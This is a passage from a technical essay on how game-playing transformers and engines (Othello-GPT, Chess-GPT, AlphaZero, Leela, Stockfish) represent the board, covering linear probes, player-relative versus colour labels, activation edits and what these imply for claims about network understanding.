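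Applying the probe trained on White's turns to Black's turns, in a transfer test like Nanda's, would be more informative. Karvonen had both sets of probes but reports no such test. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* describes chess probes as successful only with "mine" and "yours". But it cites earlier work for this, and its own chess experiments examine board states only at full stops, so it does not confirm the result independently.

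### Pawns and mirrored squares

In Othello, the relative board is enough to work out the legal moves, but in chess it isn't. Let $s$ be $+1$ when White is to move and $-1$ when Black is, and number the squares from 0 to 63, rank by rank from a1. A pawn of the side to move on square $x$ advances one step to

$$x + 8s$$

and the turn stays in the rule. If "my pawn" stands on e4 and the squares around it are empty, the legal advance is e5 for White and e3 for Black. The turn also determines where a pawn may advance two squares, where it promotes, which squares it attacks and where the king castles.

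Apart from castling, every chess piece except the pawn moves the same way for both players. A network with relative labels could therefore share most of its rules between White and Black and use the turn only for pawns and castling. With absolute labels, it would need the turn for every piece, to determine which pieces it can move or capture. Relative labels still save work in chess, but less than in Othello.

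Absolute labels also have an advantage in chess that they lack in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour. To find the colour of a piece that has moved, a network only has to find the last move to its square and check whether White or Black made it.

Karvonen's single program could also handle pawns if the network mirrored the board. A fully player-relative chess representation would combine relative colours with mirrored ranks, so the mover's pawns would always start on the second rank and advance towards the eighth. The table shows how three kinds of representation would record a pawn that has not moved.

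| Representation | White pawn on e2, White to move | Black pawn on e7, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute colours | white pawn on e2 | black pawn on e7 |
| Relative colours, fixed squares | my pawn on e2 | my pawn on e7 |
| Relative colours, mirrored squares | my pawn on e2 | my pawn on e2 |

Both pawns get the same entry only if the squares are mirrored. But PGN uses the same square names for both players, so the network would have to mirror Black's moves as it processes them and then undo the mirroring to predict the next move.

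Probes trained on both players' turns could tell these representations apart, but a probe trained on one side's turns couldn't, because it would succeed with all of them. In the next table, "limited" means a linear probe couldn't read the whole board but could still use the typical contents of each square.

| Representation in the network | One side's turns only | Absolute labels, both sides | Relative labels on fixed squares, both sides | Relative labels on mirrored squares, both sides |
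|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute colours | succeeds | succeeds | limited | limited |
| Relative colours, fixed squares | succeeds | limited | succeeds | limited |
| Relative colours, mirrored squares | succeeds | limited | limited | succeeds |

Karvonen reports results for the first two kinds of probe. His separate probes for White and Black can't substitute for a single relative probe trained on both sides' turns, because each set can learn its own directions. He did not probe for mirrored squares, so even if his results rule out absolute colours, they don't show whether Chess-GPT uses fixed or mirrored squares.

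The training games can give a network another reason to track colour. In the Stockfish games, an engine with an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) of about 3200 always played White, against versions rated between 1300 and 3200. A network trained on these games should predict strong moves for White and more varied ones for Black, even in positions that are otherwise mirror images. Colour would then help it predict moves for reasons beyond the rules, and using the same computation for both players would make its predictions less accurate. The 99.2% accuracy came from probes of this network. Karvonen found similar accuracy with the human games, where neither colour is consistently the stronger player, but those probes also saw only White's turns.

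### Deleting a piece from the board

In his second post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen tested whether Chess-GPT uses the board that his probes read. He took the network's most likely move, such as a white pawn from c2 to c3, and subtracted the probe's direction for a white pawn on c2 from the residual stream. He left the game text unchanged, sampled five new moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn.

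Across 5,000 positions, 92.0% of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the new board, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Choosing the best edit strength for each position afterwards raised the figure to about 98%, which is treated as an upper bound. Deleting the pawn on c2 also made the probe read the other white pawns less clearly.

The results suggest that the edit does more than make moves from c2 less likely, which could be enough to pass this test without changing the board. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only because the pawn was gone. An example would be a queen moving from d3 to c2.

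These edits show that the network uses the information along the probe's directions, but they do not show whether that information is colour or ownership. Karvonen calls the vector he subtracts "white pawn" in his second post and "my pawn" in his paper. Variable names in the released code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, suggest that he made the edits only on White's turns, when both names fit. Subtracting the same vector on Black's turns would distinguish the two possibilities. If the vector encodes "my pawn", subtracting it on those turns should delete a black pawn, provided that the network keeps its squares fixed.

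### Linear probes with absolute labels

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, deliberately kept the colours fixed. They trained 24 chess networks, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six collections of games. The input gives each move as a starting square and a destination, such as e2 and e4. Their linear probes use the last layer's activations at the end of every move, by either player, to classify each piece as white or black.

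For half of the networks, the probe was trained after the network, with the network's weights fixed. For the other half, the probe and the network were trained together, so the network's weights also adjusted to make the board easier to read. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes classified correctly in networks trained to predict the next token. The figures for pieces exclude squares that the probe correctly classified as empty.

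| Training games | Probe trained afterwards, all squares | Probe trained afterwards, pieces | Probe trained jointly, all squares | Probe trained jointly, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2 | 60.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| 2 million random | 91.8 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 95.5 | 88.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 96.4 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
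| 16 million from Lichess | 97.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Across all 24 networks, the probes trained afterwards had accuracies between 82% and 97%, and those trained jointly between 98% and 100%. The overall accuracy overstates how well the first group identifies pieces, because those probes are biased towards answering "empty". They get worse at naming pieces as a game goes on, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this because the number of empty squares grows.

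Even so, linear probes with absolute labels do far better in chess models than in Othello-GPT. The typical contents of each square can explain part of this, but they should help less in random games, where pieces spread more widely across the board. The probe still classified 88.1% of pieces correctly after training on 10 million random games. These networks therefore seem to encode a lot of information about colour that a linear probe can read, at least in the last layer.

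This is hard to reconcile with Karvonen's 86%, since two of the collections are his Stockfish and Lichess games. The networks differ in size and notation, and the probes read different layers and points in the text, any of which could matter. The chess result also doesn't rule out a board labelled by player, because a network can represent the board both ways. A probe for the player-relative labels on the same activations would show whether one labelling is easier to read, but Balogh and Jelasity don't make this comparison.

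The jointly trained probes show that a network can form an almost perfect linear representation of the board by colour while it learns to predict moves. But the training rewarded the network for forming this representation, so the probes' accuracy isn't evidence of what a network would learn from the games alone.

### Whether the decoded board governs the moves

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board their probes decode affects the predicted moves, and concluded that in most of the networks it has no causal role. In one test, an opponent playing White always chose the legal move after which the probe's board was most wrong, which should cause illegal moves if the network relies on that board. Against the network trained to predict the next token on 10 million random games, this attack succeeded in 54.1% of games, less often than random moves did (67.3%). An opponent that directly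 sought positions where the network favours an illegal move succeeded in 97.2%.

These success rates also count games in which the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. When only illegal moves are counted, the attack on the probe succeeded in 13.4% of games and random moves succeeded in 9.3%. By this measure, the attack also did better than random moves for 11 of the 12 networks trained on random games. The comparison isn't clean, because a game stops at the first failure of either kind, which can prevent a later failure of the other kind. But it is more consistent with a link between the decoded board and the network's moves than the overall success rates are.

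In another test, Balogh and Jelasity compare two gradients at the last layer. One gives the change to the activations that would improve the move prediction, and the other gives the change that would improve the probe's prediction of the board. The two gradients were almost at right angles in every network, so they infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the activations.

They also checked whether the illegal moves produced by the attack on the probe would have been legal on the decoded board. In networks trained on the three largest collections, at most 19.3% would have been. So the probe usually decoded the relevant part of the position correctly when the network made an illegal move. This evidence is limited, because a network can have a correct board and still miss that a move leaves its king in check.

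The choice of labels could have affected these findings. If a network chooses its moves from a relative board but also encodes the colours separately, a probe for colours would find directions that don't affect the moves, even though the network does use a board. Joint training could make this more likely, because it could lead the network to encode a colour board in the last layer that only the probe uses.

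The choice of layer probably matters more. As in the Othello networks, editing the last layer comes too late for the network to work out new moves. When Karvonen edited single layers of his 8-layer network, up to 85.5% of its moves were legal on the new board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, hardly better than the 41.0% without any edit. A relative probe at the last layer might therefore also seem unconnected to the moves. Researchers would have to test both labellings in the middle layers of the same network to separate the two explanations.

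### Separate probes for each part of a move

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) also labels pieces by colour, but its probes don't test absolute labels in the same way. Its 12-layer network was trained on 94 million Lichess games. The preprint trains five probes for each square and layer: two for the start and destination of White's move, two for those of Black's move, and one for pawn promotions by either player. It rejects the relative labels used for Othello, arguing that White and Black follow very different strategies in chess.

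Four of the five probes thus cover only one player's moves, so they can't distinguish "white" and "black" from "mine" and "yours". The promotion probe covers both players' moves, but the preprint gives no separate accuracy for it. Overall accuracy peaks at 95%, around layers 7 and 8.

The preprint's edits follow the same idea as Karvonen's. Each edit deletes the piece that the network is about to move, and its success is measured by the total probability the network gives to legal moves on the new board. This probability averaged 88.8% over almost 500,000 edits, compared with 41.0% without an edit. The edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and were less effective in later layers, although the probes stayed accurate there.

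The preprint also describes one probe trained for colour alone and another for the kind of piece. Adding their directions gives approximately the direction for a particular piece, so "white knight" is close to "white" plus "knight". This shows that different kinds of piece share a direction for colour or ownership. Comparing the "white" direction from White's moves with the one from Black's moves could show which it is. If the network stores colours, the two should match. If it stores relative labels on fixed squares, the "white" direction from White's moves should instead match the "black" direction from Black's. The probes have been released, but the preprint doesn't include this comparison.

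Its results do show why the two colours need separate analysis in chess. The success of the edits on each square looked unremarkable until Black's pieces were analysed alone. The edits failed most often for black queens on the first rank, where Black's pawns promote. White's pawns promote on the eighth rank, so combining the colours without mirroring the squares would mix each side's promotion rank with the other's home rank.

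According to its abstract, Mei's 2025 workshop paper *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN computes the position. The abstract doesn't specify whether the linear board representations are labelled by player or by colour, so it doesn't help to decide between the two.

### General language models

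All of these networks were trained only on games. Models trained on ordinary text can also play chess. According to Karvonen, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at a rating of about 1800, but its weights aren't public, so outside researchers can't probe its activations. Karvonen also trained the language model GPT-2 on an equal mix of web text and chess games. It learned to play and still wrote plausible text, but he left the study of its internal board for future work. Yuan and Søgaard's comparison of language models on Othello doesn't show whether the models represent the board by player or by colour either, because their method used no labels for the squares.

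General text might favour absolute labels. Commentary usually refers to "White's knight" or "Black's king", whoever is to move, so a model needs the colours to continue it. A model that also predicts moves might still use relative labels to do so, and probes might therefore give different results on a move list and on commentary about the same game.

Many prompts give the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, in which white pieces are capital letters and black pieces are lowercase. A probe that reads piece colours from a model given such a prompt may only be detecting letter case. A move list is a better test, because the model then has to work out the position from the moves.

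*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (October 2026) connects SmolLM3-3B, a general language model with little or no chess training, to a 240-million-parameter network from the chess engine Leela. The Leela network processes the position, and a bridge passes information from several of its layers to the language model, which therefore doesn't have to build a board. If researchers found a board inside the language model, its labels could have come from the chess engine.

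## Engines given the board from the player's side

Othello-GPT has to compute the position from a list of moves. Many game engines instead receive the position itself, often already divided into the current player's pieces and the opponent's. If a probe finds "mine" and "yours" inside such an engine, it may only be recovering the input, so its success isn't evidence that the network learned these labels. Engines can still show whether a network needs information about which player is Black and which is White.

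### AlphaZero's input planes

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as a stack of planes, each a grid the size of the board. One plane, for example, has a 1 on every square where the current player has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else.

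In chess, six planes show the current player's pieces, one for each kind, and six show the opponent's. Two more record repeated positions. The input contains these 14 planes for each of the last eight positions, plus seven planes that each hold one value across the whole board. These give the current player's colour, the number of moves played, each player's two castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The total is

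$$(6 + 6 + 2) \times 8 + 7 = 119$$

Go needs only one plane of stones for each player, so its total is $2 \times 8 + 1 = 17$. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero used the same 17 planes.

AlphaZero also turns the board towards the current player. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explains that the input rotates the board by 180 degrees when Black is to move. The table shows part of the position after White opens by moving a pawn from e2 to e4.

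| On the board, Black to move | Absolute colours, fixed squares | AlphaZero's input |
|---|---|---|
| White's advanced pawn | white pawn on e4 | opponent's pawn on d5 |
| White's king | white king on e1 | opponent's king on d8 |
| Black's king | black king on e8 | own king on d1 |
| Black's queen | black queen on d8 | own queen on e1 |
| Black's king's pawn | black pawn on e7 | own pawn on d2 |
| Whose turn it is | separate entry: Black | colour plane: Black |

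Both encodings contain the same information, because the colour plane allows a program to convert one into the other.

Silver and colleagues give no reason for choosing the player's side. They write that training "worked robustly for many reasonable choices" of representation, so AlphaZero's strength doesn't show that an engine needs pieces labelled by player rather than colour. Turning the board probably helps because the pawns of the player to move always advance in the same direction. AlphaZero is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every square, so a filter that detects a pawn's possible captures works for both players.

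Castling still differs by colour on a rotated board. White castles kingside from e1 to g1, and Black from d1 to b1. The network therefore needs the player's colour to castle correctly. It could get this from the colour plane or from the king's square, since a king that can still castle is on its starting square.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, also receives the pieces labelled as "own" and "opponent's", but it mirrors the ranks instead of rotating the board. Both kings start on e1 and castle kingside to g1, so colour no longer affects the legal moves. Mirroring also swaps light and dark squares. Black's bishop on c8 stands on a light square, but in Leela's input it appears on c1, a dark square. AlphaZero's rotation moves the same bishop to f1, which is light. Researchers who probe Leela for "my light-squared bishop" therefore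 have to decide whether "light-squared" refers to the actual board or the input.

Stockfish evaluates positions with a small network called NNUE, which encodes every position twice, once from White's side and once from Black's. Each encoding labels pieces as that player's own or the opponent's. The same first-layer weights process both encodings, and Stockfish then passes the two results to the next layer, starting with the result for the player whose turn it is.

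This arrangement saves computation. A move usually changes only a few entries in each encoding, so Stockfish can adjust the first layer's sums instead of recalculating them. If it used a single board seen from the mover's side, nearly every entry would change each turn. NNUE thus keeps the stability of absolute colours while giving the later layers a player-relative order. Stable labels are useful here because NNUE, unlike Othello-GPT, carries a board forward from one move to the next.

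### Concepts labelled to match the input

McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on AlphaZero's chess network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each. Using positions from 100,000 human games, they tested for 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 of their own. Because AlphaZero's input shows the board from the current player's side, they labelled the concepts "mine" and "opponent" and named squares as if that player had White. The concepts include whether the current player can capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatens checkmate.

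Many of these probes succeed. A probe for Stockfish's overall score reaches an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, once the network has trained for 64,000 steps. (An $r^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.) To see what the network adds, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the input. Probes can read how many pieces each player has from the input and from every layer, at every stage of training, so AlphaZero doesn't have to learn whose pieces are whose. By contrast, accuracy for threats of checkmate rises through the layers, so the network computes what those pieces can do.

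The choice of labels also affects how well piece counts predict AlphaZero's estimate of who will win. McGrath and colleagues fitted

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot d + b)$$

where $d$ contains the current player's number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens minus the opponent's. After 128,000 training steps, the weights $w$ came close to the values that chess players conventionally give the pieces. If $d$ had instead been White's pieces minus Black's, it would have had the wrong sign on Black's turns. With equal numbers of turns for each side, the weights would have largely cancelled out, as though AlphaZero put no value on a queen.

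These probes don't show whether AlphaZero also computes absolute colours. The input's colour plane shows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't combine the turn with "own" and "opponent's" pieces to identify the white ones. Knowing where pieces usually stand wouldn't help much either, because the board is turned so that the pieces of the player to move start at the bottom, whichever colour they are. If a linear probe for white and black pieces failed on the input but succeeded in a later layer, this would suggest that the network had computed their colours.

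The colours in the study's diagrams can also mislead, because McGrath and colleagues always draw the current player's pieces as white. To find out what single activations respond to, they measured how each one varies with the pieces in 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation responds to opposing pawns in the centre from the first layer to the last, which shows that information from the input can persist through the whole network. Its diagram doesn't show that the network distinguishes White's pawns from Black's.

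### Where colour matters in Hex and Go

In Hex, Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with a chain of pieces, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. If the input labels pieces as the current player's or the opponent's but keeps every cell in place, the network still needs to know which edges the current player has to connect. The input could include whether Black or White is to move, or it could swap rows and columns on White's turns so that both players always build from top to bottom.

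In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style network trained on a 9×9 Hex board. The network's first layer has separate weights for the current player's pieces, which implies that the input already divides pieces by player. The probes predict whether a board contains a useful pattern, such as a "bridge", two pieces that a player can connect in either of two ways. For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards. In boards without the pattern, they scattered the pieces that would have formed it, so that a probe can't succeed just by counting pieces.

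In a control experiment on Hex, researchers moved every cell to a random but consistent place and retrained the probes. The probes did better on the real boards, especially for patterns connected to the edges, so the network recognises arrangements that matter in Hex. The experiment doesn't show whether the network represents those patterns by player or by colour, because scrambling the cells doesn't change whose pieces they hold and the labels mark only whether a pattern is present. To test this, researchers could place the same bridge on boards for both players and train separate probes for "my bridge" and "Black's bridge".

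Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the network can use these patterns to win. In their example, White plays into one of the two gaps in Black's bridge and Black has to answer in the other, so the bridge belongs to the side to move. By the end of training, the network could use every pattern that helps its owner connect, but this doesn't show how the network stores ownership.

In Go, colour matters even when the relative board is complete, because White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. Suppose the current player has $d$ more points on the board than the opponent, and let $s$ be $+1$ if that player is Black and $-1$ if White. With a komi of 7.5, the final margin is

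$$d - 7.5\,s$$

In Go with a 7.5-point komi, a player who is five points ahead on the board loses by 2.5 as Black but wins by 12.5 as White. Labelling the stones as the player's or the opponent's makes the two positions look the same, so the network also needs the player's colour to predict the winner.

Leela Zero, an open-source Go network separate from Leela Chess Zero, has two input planes that indicate which colour is to move. Haoxing Du explains in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) that one is filled with ones when Black is to move, and the other when White is. Leela Zero otherwise copies AlphaGo Zero, whose single colour plane slightly favoured Black. Convolutional layers fill the area outside the board with zeros, so the network can detect the board's edge from a plane of ones but not from a plane of zeros. With two planes, one is always filled with ones, so the network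 can detect the edge this way on both players' turns.

Du writes that Leela Zero has no concept of black or white stones, only of its own and its opponent's. Some of its channels track each player's stones through all 40 blocks of layers. This resembles what Nanda found in Othello-GPT, except that Leela Zero's input already labelled the stones by player. The network may still use colour. A reader of Du's post asked how it could account for komi without knowing who was Black, and another reader pointed to the two colour planes in the input.

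The second reader also recalled experiments that set these planes to values between 0 and 1 to simulate a smaller komi. Some of the smaller models gave reasonable evaluations, while some of the larger ones behaved nonsensically. This informal evidence suggests that the planes affect the network's output. A more systematic test would swap the two planes, leave the stones unchanged and measure the change in predicted outcome. The change should be large in close games and small when one player is far ahead.

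Swapping the planes would also be a useful check on Du's main experiment, which studied ladders. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones towards the edge, and the group escapes if a friendly stone lies in its path. Du compared 50 pairs of boards with and without such a stone. The network gave the chasing move a probability of about 39.7% when the path was clear and 3.4% when it was blocked. Copying a single channel's activations in the first five layers from the blocked board to the clear one produced 79.9% of the difference in log probability between the two boards.

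Black was always the attacker and the player to move in these boards. Du argues that this loses no generality, because the network only distinguishes its own stones from the opponent's. That is true of the stone planes, but on White's turns the colour planes would differ and the player to move would receive komi. A player who is ahead may prefer a different move, so the experiment doesn't show how much the result depends on colour.

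### Whose pieces are "mine" in a future position?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studies how a Leela Chess Zero network takes later moves into account before choosing a move. The network is a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters and one token for each square. The version studied receives only the current position.

In a sequence of three moves, the current player makes the first and third, and the opponent makes the second. The network could keep "mine" attached to the current player throughout, or it could switch labels for the opponent's reply, which would let it use the same computation to find good moves for both. McGrath and colleagues' results for AlphaZero fit the first option better, at least for simple moves. They found one pattern of activations for the current player's possible diagonal moves and another for the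 opponent's. But listing the squares an opponent can reach takes less computation than choosing the opponent's best reply, so a network might handle the two tasks differently.

Researchers could test this in Leela by comparing the activations linked to an expected reply with those in the position where it is the opponent's turn to play it. They would first have to mirror the squares, because Leela's input flips the board between the two positions.

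Another test would compare the two labellings on individual features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) interprets features by finding the squares where they are most active, then checks each interpretation against a rule. Researchers could write each rule twice, for example once for "my knight" and once for "White's knight", and see which version better predicts the feature's activity on both players' turns.

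### Learning relative labels from absolute ones

A better test of whether a network learns relative labels would give it absolute colours and the turn separately. Forsyth-Edwards Notation does this by recording each piece's colour and marking the side to move with a "w" or "b". The 2024 chess transformer by Ruoss and colleagues reads positions in this notation. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes it as trained on Stockfish's evaluations to play without external search. Its playing strength doesn't show whether it learned relative labels, because it could combine the colours with the turn at any point between input and output.

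Linear probes trained on both players' turns should give opposite results at the input of the two kinds of network:

| | Input divided by player | Input with colours and a separate turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relative labels at the input | readable | not fully readable |
| Absolute labels at the input | not fully readable | readable |
| Evidence of new labels in later layers | absolute labels become readable | relative labels become readable |

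In a network that reads Forsyth-Edwards Notation, an attention head can copy whose turn it is to each piece's token, and an MLP can then combine that with the piece's colour. The network could therefore label pieces as the current player's or the opponent's after a single layer. An untrained copy of the network would again serve as the baseline, since it could mix the turn with the colours by chance.

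The probes would also have to cover fixed and mirrored squares, as they would for Chess-GPT. If the probes could read relative labels only from the trained network, and editing those labels changed its moves on both players' turns, this would show that the network had learned a representation its input didn't provide.

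## What the choice of labels does to an interpretation

Li and colleagues claimed that Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly. The three findings they based this on have all held up, but the claim failed because it also depended on an assumption about the labels that they had not tested.

### The step that failed

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Linear probes can't reliably tell black discs from white ones in Othello-GPT's activations.
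2. Non-linear probes can, and they do much worse on an untrained network.
3. When researchers edit the activations through a non-linear probe, the predicted moves fit the edited board.
4. If the network represented the board linearly, a linear probe for black, white and empty would succeed.
5. The network therefore represents the board non-linearly.

Statement 4 is false because a linear probe tests only whether one particular label is a weighted sum of the activations. A probe for colour can fail even if the network represents the board linearly using relative labels, which mark each piece as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Relative labels describe the same position once we know whose turn it is, but colour is the relative label multiplied by the turn, and a weighted sum can't multiply two features.

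Without statement 4, the findings still show that the network learned something about the board and uses it to predict moves. That was the original study's main conclusion, and it doesn't depend on whether the network represents the board by player or by colour.

The successful edits made it easier to conclude, mistakenly, that the network's board representation was non-linear. Nanda took them as a sign that later layers might use such a representation directly, but edits through a colour probe can also work by changing a board represented relative to the current player.

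Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg had made opposite predictions about the format of the board representation. As Nanda understood it, Olah had recorded in advance his prediction that the underlying representation would be linear. That prediction followed from a general hypothesis that networks store features as directions, so its success supports the hypothesis better than an explanation devised after the result would.

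A failed linear probe is therefore evidence only that the network does not represent the board linearly under the chosen labels at the layer probed. The network may still represent the board linearly under other labels or at another layer, or represent it nonlinearly.

If researchers could blame every failed probe on its labels, no probe could count against linear representation. They could even define a label as whatever the activations contain along some direction, which would make it linear by definition. The labels need a definition that doesn't refer to the activations, and they should predict something besides the probe's accuracy. Relative labels meet both conditions. They can be computed from the position and the turn with a single multiplication, and they predict that the same vector will make a disc black on Black's turns and white on White's.

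### A neuron for squared distance

Nanda and colleagues also give an example in which the choice between linear and non-linear seems to be a matter of convention. Suppose a network computes the gravitational force between two objects with Newton's law:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{d^2}$$

If researchers find a neuron whose activation equals the square of a distance $d$, they could call it a non-linear representation of $d$ or a linear representation of $d^2$. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They credit the analogy to Wattenberg, who had expected the network to represent the board non-linearly.

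In this example the choice of label does look like a matter of convention. A distance can't be negative, so $d$ and $d^2$ determine each other, and every experiment on the neuron has two correct descriptions. Adding $\delta$ to its activation raises the squared distance by $\delta$, which changes the distance from $d$ to $\sqrt{d^2+\delta}$. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe that predicts $d$ from $d^2$ still explains 15/16 of the variance in $d$, or about 94%.

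The Othello labels are less interchangeable. A disc known only to be MINE is about equally likely to be black or white. A network could store the relative label without storing colour, so what it stores is partly a question of fact. But Othello-GPT's activations also encode whose turn it is, so anyone who prefers colours can still translate each result by adding a condition about the turn.

Some experiments favour one description over the other more strongly than others do. Editing gives fairly direct evidence that the network represents the board by player, because one vector per square works on both players' turns, even though its effect in terms of colour reverses between turns. Researchers trained the probe that supplied the vector on player-relative labels, but that choice could not have made the predicted moves change as expected.

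The attention patterns depend less on the researchers' choice of labels, because they can be seen without labelling any squares. A head that alternates between odd and even moves follows a different colour each turn, but always the same player relative to whose turn it is.

Neuron 1393 is useful evidence because Nanda first described it in terms of colour, so he could not have read relative labels into it at that stage. His two patterns then became one when described with relative labels.

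Translating these interpretations into colours doesn't make them false, but it makes each one longer, because each then needs an extra condition about whose turn it is. This is a good reason to prefer relative labels when explaining how Othello-GPT predicts moves. By the same standard, $d^2$ is the better label for the gravity neuron, because the next step divides by it. The better label depends on the task, though. A network that also had to predict which colour wins would need to combine the relative board with the turn, and colour might then be the simpler label in some of its layers.

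### What "mine" refers to

In Othello-GPT, MINE means that a disc belongs to the side to move. Nanda explains the label by noting that the network predicts both Black's and White's moves. It processes every place in the move list in parallel, so the same disc can be MINE at one place and YOURS at the next during a single run. So the label doesn't refer to one player that the network represents as itself throughout the game.

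The label is also not evidence that the network has a preference for winning. The network learned from random legal moves and was trained only to predict the next one. The version trained on championship games learned from players who were trying to win, but it had to predict the loser's moves as well as the winner's. Evidence of a preference for winning would have to come from the moves the network favoured, for instance if they led to more discs for one player.

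*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* uses the labels CURRENT and OPPONENT, which are less likely to mislead than MINE and YOURS. It also calls this view of the board "egocentric", but the word only means that the labels depend on whose turn it is. Changing the labels would not change the result of any probe or edit.

### Two philosophical readings

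The relabelling has also come up in the debate over whether neural networks understand anything. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) treats understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguishes three levels: concepts, the state of the world, and general principles. It places Othello-GPT at the second level because the model updates a representation of the board as the game changes.

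Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A classifier with the right background knowledge could find jet streams in the climate model's output, even if no variable in the model stands for one. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the sceptic argues that a non-linear probe's success shouldn't persuade us that Othello-GPT understands the board. Beckmann and Queloz reply with what they call the "argument from linearity": a linear probe can read the whole board once its labels are relative, so the network has organised the information in a form that people can follow, though it could have encoded it in a tangled one.

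This reply depends on the choice of labels. The network was the same before and after the relabelling, so the early failure with black and white was not good evidence for the sceptic. Linear readability may not separate the network from a climate model either. A climate model normally stores wind speeds, and one simple measure of a jet stream, the westerly wind averaged over a band of the upper atmosphere, is a weighted sum of them. A linear probe could therefore find that measure in the climate model too.

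Beckmann and Queloz give two further arguments: edits to the board change the predicted moves, and the probe's directions mirror the board's layout. When they projected these directions onto two dimensions, neighbouring squares landed near each other and the rows and columns roughly formed a grid. They add that Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of this pattern even with probes on random projections of the moves, and that their analysis doesn't test whether the network uses the layout. They also limit their conclusion because the network seems to rely on simpler rules near the end of a game.

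In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and if stable "bridge principles" connect its internal states to the target. This standard doesn't require a linear format. He concludes that Othello-GPT meets it whether researchers decode its board as black and white or as mine and theirs.

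The labels matter more for Freeborn's wider hypothesis that networks often have a "fractured" understanding. One symptom is symbolic misalignment, in which a network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of its subject. Freeborn describes the Othello case as a milder version of this, but he also writes that "mine" and "theirs" fit the symmetries of the task better than "black" and "white" do. If so, the network's variables fit the game but didn't match the researchers' first description of the board. Othello-GPT is then a poor example of misalignment, though it illustrates his point that structure can stay hidden until researchers find the right variables.

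The two papers also differ on how familiar the labels are. Beckmann and Queloz say that the network's format matches the game as a human player sees it, whereas Nanda had called the network "alien and unintuitive" because he needed to stop thinking in black and white. Both descriptions are partly right, because human players distinguish their own discs from their opponent's but don't change sides after every move.

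### Probes that separate the square from the label

An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. Nothing in its design connects "D4 is MINE" with "D5 is MINE" or with "D4 is EMPTY". The probes in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* learn one vector $u_q$ for each square $q$ and one vector $f_\ell$ for each label $\ell$. A matrix $B(x)$, computed from the activations $x$, combines them into a score:

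$$\text{score}(q,\ell) = u_q^{\top}\, B(x)\, f_\ell$$

The probe uses 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, and reaches 99% accuracy. The paper compares it with the ordinary probe compressed by truncated singular value decomposition, a standard general-purpose method. The compressed probe reaches only 85% with about the same number of weights, and needs about one and a half times as many to reach 99%.

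One axis of the learned label vectors separates EMPTY from filled squares, and another separates CURRENT from OPPONENT. Black-and-white labels would share the first axis but not the second. In the learned square vectors, about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours are also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explain 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are.

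Some of this structure comes from the boards rather than the network. In a control, the researchers replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors that encoded the same positions, and row and column distances still explained 24% of the variation. For a probe trained on boards with randomly assigned discs, the figure was 3%. The difference between the 54% for Othello-GPT's real activations and the 24% in the control suggests that the network adds spatial structure. The researchers do not claim that Othello-GPT builds its board by combining square vectors with label vectors.

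These probes rely on human choices, as ordinary ones do. The researchers supplied the labels CURRENT, OPPONENT and EMPTY, and the idea that a position consists of labelled squares. They note that users of the method have to know in advance what structure to look for.

The new design wouldn't have rescued black and white, either. Every entry of $B(x)$ is a weighted sum of activations, and the square and label vectors are fixed after training. The final score is therefore still a weighted sum, so it can't combine a disc's owner with the turn. A probe for colour would need to multiply two readings of the activations, for example

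$$\hat c = (a \cdot x)(b \cdot x)$$

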